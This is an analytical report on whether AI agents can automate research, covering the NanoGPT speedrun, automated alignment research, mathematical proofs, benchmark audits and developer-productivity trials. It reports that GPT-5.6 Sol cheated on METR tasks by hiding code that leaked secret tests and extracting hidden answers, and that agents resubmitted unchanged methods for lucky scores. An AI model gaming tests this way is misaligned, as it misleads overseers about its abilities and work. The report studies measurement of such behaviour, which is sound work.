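An agent's judgement should matter less when every attempt gets a score. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a good test of this because a training run takes under two minutes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents had beaten a human baseline in the speedrun. Such a result does not show whether spending the same money on people would have achieved more, but METR (2026) proposed a measure that does.

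The measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. Agents tend to find the easy gains quickly and then slow down, so the agent makes more progress below that budget and people make more above it. METR estimated the human effort from interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, the 16 hours of human work needed for each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500.

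METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days, mostly on experiments. It reran the agents' solutions many times because lucky timings had made their progress look larger than it was. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point. People would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

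The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, because its figure leaves out earlier research and much of the time contestants spent thinking and talking. If so, the true horizons are longer. The agents also began from a record that already included some AI-written improvements, which left fewer easy gains.

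The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but those ideas supplied only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and such changes are less useful for training other models. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, largely by adjusting the same few settings. It also rebuilt the code that feeds data to the processors, which the maintainer liked best. The maintainer rejected a trick that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target score.

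A clear score was therefore not enough for rapid progress on a problem that skilled people had already worked on for two years. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But METR tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do much better than either would alone.

### Agents against 28 safety researchers

Opus 4.8 did far better in a trial at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score, shared it with the others and tried again.

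The score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time and training raised that to 80%, the method had achieved half the possible improvement. Each method had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and it scored zero if even one did not improve. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

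For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted an idea without ever seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs for two days. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. In three of the seven cases, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both preserved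 the model's abilities and scored above zero.

Another part of the study is more relevant to judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which is evidence against the view that agents need people to choose a direction for them, at least in a field with a large literature. But the agents relied heavily on that literature, and choosing a direction takes little judgement when published work already shows what succeeds. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach.

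The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains did not come only from fitting the tests. The study's monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is a small example of a model doing useful work on a more capable one, as forecasts of rapid progress describe. But the work addressed faults that Anthropic could already measure, and it improved the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

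### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest results on open questions come from mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of those points lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier result. According to the published account, the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed it.

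OpenAI's agents followed in September with a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Lean checked the proof, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the one mathematicians cared about, and that review was unfinished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. OpenAI later said that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. It also released two results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

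These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI systems cannot recognise a dead end, since a system that starts with 600 ideas and ends with one proof has abandoned nearly all of them. The proofs are weaker evidence about whether AI systems can choose what to work on, because the famous problems had already been posed.

It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes approach came from people. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a way to make fluid equations break down under an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year extending it to smooth forces, with help from Claude and Codex, and published proofs for two related sets of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its own investigation ruled out any influence from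 his Codex prompts. The result is evidence that OpenAI's agents can carry out a plan, but it is much weaker evidence of research judgement if they started from a promising approach that people had found than if they found it themselves. No public evidence settles which happened, and Gusev and Bernal Neira do not try to.

### Whether agents need a checkable answer

A score or a proof checker replaces much of the judgement an agent would otherwise need. It shows the agent what evidence counts, when an approach has stalled, and when to stop. The agent still has to come up with ideas, which is the part of judgement that went well in the shadow evaluations. This would explain why Opus 4.8 did so well on Anthropic's benchmarks and so badly on the Personas question. It would also explain the speedrun result, where the score was just as clear but people had already used most of the easy ideas.

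In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick gains in narrow areas where success is easy to measure, such as the efficiency of AI systems, but doubt that these can produce explosive progress. The study of the shadow evaluations, which they helped to run, is more cautious, saying that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they still can't write a decent conference paper.

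There are reasons to think the restriction will last. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when research is hard to supervise, agents can produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Training a model on judgements that miss such errors could teach it to be persuasive instead of right. Feedback can also be slow. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, whereas some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

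Agents can also produce work faster than researchers can check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave off-the-shelf agents a topic or a field, supplied no ideas and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, but they expect a full review to take months and do not yet know how much of the work is new.

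However, experts can make open-ended work more checkable than it looks. The scientists in Lee and colleagues' trial could not say in advance what the right answer was, but they could list what a good paper would have to establish. An AI company could train models against thousands of such lists, much as it now trains them on programming tasks. Experts would still have to write the lists, and a paper could meet every item but address a dull question.

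AI reviewers might provide the feedback instead. In the shadow evaluations, one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted any. A company could in principle use a reviewer that strict to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers for it to review, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak human-written papers, with the authors' names removed, would show whether they can tell the difference.

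## Audits of what benchmarks measure

Agents did best in these trials when they had a score to raise. Most forecasts of rapid AI progress also start from scores, treating benchmark results as evidence of ability. A benchmark score is usually the share of problems a system passes, and several things besides ability can change that share.

| Source of error | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
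| Contamination | The model met the problems or their answers in training | Raises it |
| Faulty grading | A test rejects correct work or accepts bad work | Lowers it or raises it |
| Cheating | The model exploits a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem | Raises it, unless the testers notice and count a failure |
| Choice of harness | The software around the model gives it better or worse tools, memory and instructions | Raises it or lowers it |
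| Lenient success bar | The headline figure requires success only half the time | Raises the reported time horizon |
| Tasks unlike real work | The problems are tidier than the work they stand for | None, but the score usually overstates ability at work |

Critics of short timelines mostly cite benchmark errors that overstate the ability of AI systems, but auditors have also found large errors that understate it.

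### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding ability. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the code and the report and writes a change to the code, and the benchmark then runs tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

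That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A test can be unfair in this way if, for example, it requires a function name that the bug report never mentions. Someone who fixed all 500 bugs properly but chose different names from the original programmers might score only about 84%.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. The two errors don't simply cancel out, because contamination can help most on the problems with unfair tests, where a model that has memorized the original fix may also have memorized the function name. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly measure memorization. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

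OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so we can learn little from its audit about how often the tests accept bad patches. METR studied that in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, so METR adjusted its results for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Even then, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

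The agents had one attempt and could not revise their patches after review, as human contributors normally do. The result is therefore better evidence that the tests pass patches below the maintainers' quality standard than that the agents could not have met that standard. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Faulty grading can also produce a false plateau. If the answer key for a mathematics problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly fails it, so scores level off below 100% even if models keep improving. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. On the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*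 (2026).

The best score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems was about 5% in July 2025. Corrections to the problems explain very little of the rise since then. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to pass, a 5% score on the full set would mean only about 9% on the rest.

### One model with two scores

Astra's results also show how much a harness can affect a benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

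The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which does not depend on who built the model. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can work with at one time. A long game can produce more moves and screens than the context can hold. If the software discards the wrong ones, the model may lose a rule it discovered earlier.

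Both scores are accurate, but they suit different purposes. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The 99.9% better reflects what OpenAI can get from Astra with all its tools, which matters more for whether an AI company can automate its own research. Mixing the two scores in one trend is a mistake. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, so Astra's Standard score is an improvement of about 33 points in six weeks. Using the 99.9% instead would make the improvement about 70 points and credit the model with much of the effect of better software.

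Harnesses have affected METR's time horizons much less. When METR (2026) moved from its own testing software to a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in the old software to 78 in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had task scores that differed by a statistically significant amount, and both scored higher in the old software.

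Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which are often part of the harness, rather than from larger models. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt that more compute alone will continue the trend. It is a weaker reason to expect slower automation, since a company can use the tools even if the model depends on them.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

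The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from single steps in software work to machine-learning research problems. For some tasks, METR records how long people with the right expertise take, and for others it estimates the time. A program scores each attempt by a model. METR then fits a curve for each model of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

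When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The number b controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Recent models' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's earlier set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If success follows a logistic curve in the natural log of task length, those two points imply a slope, b, of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would have a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, but it would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

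Because the curve is this flat, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5's success rate on tasks of nearly five hours rose from 50% to 55%, and the curve kept its shape, the horizon would lengthen by about 40%. A few faulty tests, lucky runs or undetected cases of cheating among the long tasks can therefore move the horizon by hours.

METR's January suite has few long tasks to average over. It includes 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the previous suite, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. If all of METR's times were double the true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would be unaffected. If only the times for the longest tasks were doubled, recent models' horizons would be doubled but older models' would not, and progress would look faster than it was.

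The mix of subjects also matters. *How to game the METR plot* found that the original suite had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have limited the model's training in hacking for safety reasons. It adds that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training on such contests, but gives no evidence that anyone did this on purpose. Even so, a few extra successes in one narrow field could have looked like a general advance.

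METR has fixed some of these weaknesses. In its January 2026 revision, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 more, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to game. It also added more long tasks, which narrowed the uncertainty. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%.

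But the models improved faster than the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about fifteen months of progress. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

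### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

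Testers can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is then 40%, 70% or 57%, depending on the rule. With a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, those rates correspond to these horizons:

| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
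|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

The example is invented, but METR's result depended so heavily on detecting and classifying cheating that METR did not consider any of its June figures robust.

None of the three rules for scoring runs in which a model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved the task without the shortcut. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve without cheating, which seems unlikely if it cheats when it is stuck.

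The strict rule seems the most useful for forecasting automated research, because an AI company cannot use an experiment whose result the agent faked, however capable the agent is. But METR notes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be easy to fix. If developers trained models to stop cheating, a low horizon under the strict rule could rise quickly without any change in underlying skill.

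### Objections to METR's graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, a stronger claim than most critics make. He relies partly on differences that METR itself has listed between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

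Each of these makes the work easier for an AI agent. For example, an engineer moving a company's customer records to a new database must find out which departments use the old one, get them to agree on a date, and avoid losing any data, because some losses are permanent. A benchmark version would supply both databases, the required format, and as many attempts as the budget allows. An agent could pass it reliably and still be unsafe to leave alone with the real job.

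Witkin's other main complaint is that METR's human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the horizon literally, as the length of job an AI system can take over. The horizons are too long if the testers were slower than the people who normally do such work, and too short if they were faster. The bias matters less for the growth rate, because the same human times apply to every model. To distort the growth rate, it would have to differ between short and long tasks, which could most easily happen in the 26 long tasks without measured times.

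METR's researchers have acknowledged much of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* called it "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact" and noted that the systems of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. But METR also found that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, which supports the method. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of METR's authors has replied to critics of the method and believes the central findings hold.

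The link between how long tasks take humans and how often models succeed at them shows that the scale measures something consistent, since the link would be hard to explain if the tasks were an arbitrary collection. But it was found in METR's own tasks, so it can't show that the same relation holds in an office where nobody has written down what counts as success. Witkin is right that this gap exists, though "almost nothing" seems too strong for a measure that separates models so clearly within software work.

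Marcus, who objects to the 50% success bar, disputes that Claude Mythos Preview "broke" METR's graph. He argues that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. He is right, since the model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in the data Malo and colleagues used, well inside the range METR's tasks cover.

The choice of success threshold has had much less effect on the pace of improvement. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled about 4.1 times and the 80% horizon about 3.6 times. Comparisons over short periods can be more misleading. When Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% threshold in late 2025, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

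No one has published comparable figures for 95% or 99% reliability, which Marcus also wants. They would be hard to produce with those 228 tasks, because the scoring must be more reliable than the model being tested. If 3% of the tests rejected correct work, a perfect model would score 97%, and a 99% horizon could not be measured.

Marcus's remaining objection is that software horizons are too narrow in scope. A model with a sixteen-hour software horizon may be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, and many engineers oversee projects that last months or years. The film example is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general intelligence, but it matters less to a forecast about AI research, where software is a large part of the job. The long projects matter more to that forecast, because engineers must keep revising the plan as circumstances change.

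### METR's update of November 2026

By the autumn, METR had begun to test models in other ways. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, and in another the model judged conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days and had the chance to edit the published summary.

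On 20 November, METR replaced its public graph, to which it had added no new models since May. The full title of the accompanying study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One contributor, Nikola Jurkovic, also helped to build AI 2027's timeline model.

The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The continued improvement is evidence against one objection to the old graph, that progress might have slowed unnoticed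 on tasks too long for the old suite to measure. It is weaker evidence of progress on work that a program cannot check.

METR tested that kind of work directly in two tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first of these is unusually close to real research judgement. Someone who designs an evaluation has to decide which ability matters, find a task that isolates it and anticipate how a model could pass without that ability. The graders are also the people who would use the result. However, they work at a single organisation and may have particular tastes, so they might have rejected evaluations that others would have found useful.

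Models have improved even on this task. METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". For these ratings to be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, the bar must be lower than usefulness. The ratings count against the strong view that training on checkable tasks does not improve judgement at all. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

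Newsroom America also quotes Sayash Kapoor, who helped run the shadow evaluations. He welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The two studies used different tasks and graders but found agents weak in the same areas, which makes the finding more credible than either study would alone.

### From a test score to performance at work

A benchmark needs to be checked against real work, much as a company that gives job applicants a programming test can later check whether those with high scores became good employees. If they did, the company has evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Otherwise, the test measured something else, even if it was marked carefully.

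An AI company could audit time-horizon benchmarks by collecting research tasks as they arise, before anyone knows whether an agent will succeed. It would include tasks that no program can grade, have staff estimate each task's length in advance, and let the people who need the work decide whether it is good enough. If a model with an eight-hour benchmark horizon completed half of the eight-hour tasks, the benchmark would be accurate. If it completed half of the one-hour tasks, the benchmark horizon would be eight times too long for this work. If models with longer benchmark horizons did no better than the others, the benchmark would be useless for predicting performance on these tasks.

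The relation would also have to hold for models released after the company measured it, because a developer could train on tasks like the benchmark's and raise the score without improving the work. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks are the closest public evidence of this kind.

Agreement between benchmarks is a poor substitute for auditing them, because many share the same weakness. Naam points out that testers favour tasks that can be scored mechanically, which selects for clear-cut problems. Developers can also use mechanical scores for reinforcement learning, so training helps most on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of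 unusual machine-learning tasks that models do without outside tools, although the data were too limited to rule one out.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but it warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a more basic objection to drawing any trend in AI ability. It argues that ability has no good scale, because its units, unlike degrees Celsius, are not guaranteed to represent equal increases. On this view, apparent exponential growth or levelling off may be an artefact of the chosen measure. The argument is strong against claims about intelligence in general, but it applies only partly to time horizons, because hours of work have a meaning outside the test. Whether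 an agent can finish half of a company's forty-hour tasks is a factual question, even if nobody can say how much cleverer it is than one that can finish half of the twenty-hour tasks.

An exaggerated horizon does not necessarily make a forecast useless. Let r be the number of times by which the benchmark horizon exceeds the horizon at work:

horizon at work = benchmark horizon / r

A constant r, such as Naam's ratio of 16, only delays the forecast, by log₂(r) doublings. If r is 8 and the doubling time is four months, the delay is three doublings, or one year.

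If r grows, the horizon at work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon. Suppose r doubles once a year while the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year. One of those three doublings reflects the increase in r, so the horizon at work doubles only twice a year, or every six months. The table starts from a benchmark horizon of 16 hours and a horizon at work of two hours.

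| Target horizon | Benchmark reaches it in | Real work reaches it if r stays at 8 | Real work reaches it if r doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 14 months | 26 months | 38 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 40 months | 60 months |

A constant r delays both targets by 12 months, but a growing r delays the work-month by 24 months and the work-year by 32, so a forecaster cannot correct for it by adding a fixed allowance. If r doubled every four months, as fast as the benchmark horizon, the horizon on real work would not grow at all. The ratio could also shrink, for instance if companies built better harnesses for their own work or rewrote their procedures to suit the agents.

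Some benchmark errors are more likely than others to stay constant. A uniform bias in METR's human times would leave r unchanged. Contamination could increase r as more test problems and solutions appear online, and so could cheating if newer models did more of it and testers missed it. Faulty answer keys have the opposite effect, because they lower scores most when models are close to solving every problem.

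METR's study of code patches is one of the few attempts to measure trends in both test scores and maintainers' approval on the same problems. Approval rose roughly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, as would be expected if the tests increasingly overstated ability. METR called the difference only suggestive because the study covered a handful of models and three software projects.

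## Experiments and field studies of software work

A randomised trial can test whether people finish their own work sooner with AI, which no coding benchmark measures. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

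Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant. They were wrong even about whether AI had helped them, which is a reason for caution about self-reported uplift such as the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

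Other early trials found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in all. A random subset got a tool that suggests the next piece of code, which raised the number of tasks they completed by 26% (standard error 10 percentage points). The effect of AI on programming depends on the tool, the developer and the code, so no single figure will fit every case.

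### When developers will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the first interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

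METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

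Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. Using AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find no effect.

METR thinks this problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. Based on its interviews, METR also believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

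The 4% therefore doesn't prove that AI coding tools barely help. The refusals aren't proof of an enormous benefit either, since people refused because of what they expected AI to do for them, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials that assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably make recruiting even harder.

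### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

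The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise was a company-wide trend that may have had causes other than AI. To account for that trend, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output, over the same months, of developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

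Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and more productive developers may use more AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

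A public target can also tempt people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against that here. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, though the number of bug fixes is hard to interpret because some may have repaired faults that AI introduced.

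Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's first group, who worked on mature projects, did so badly.

The company had no limit on AI spending, many new repositories and managers who wanted AI to succeed. He and his colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound on what the industry should expect. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in the nine months to April 2026. That is still small compared with an engineer's salary, so cost probably didn't limit the gain.

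Human review was harder to expand. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. Given the percentages above, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

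He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes after adopting AI, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Both measures would miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to modify later.

### From lines of code to software people use

A merged change is only one part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A fair comparison group is hard to find because so many developers now use AI, so they matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work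 alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What a developer produces | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Most of the seventeenfold rise in lines of code disappears before anyone else looks at them. Part of the rise may be due to the wordiness of AI-written code. The increase shrinks little between commits and pull requests, but falls sharply again between pull requests and releases, when people have to review changes, combine them and decide that a version is ready.

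The last two rows may understate the gain. A team that releases a new version every month might keep that schedule but put twice as many improvements in each version, so its number of releases would stay the same. A developer who does far more work on one project would still count as working on one project.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, half the minimum that Thomas Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output. If coding is half the work, the formula used earlier for research implies that, at this elasticity, tenfold faster coding would make the work as a whole twice as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. The two estimates concern different kinds of work, but the lower one at least shows that weak substitution is realistic.

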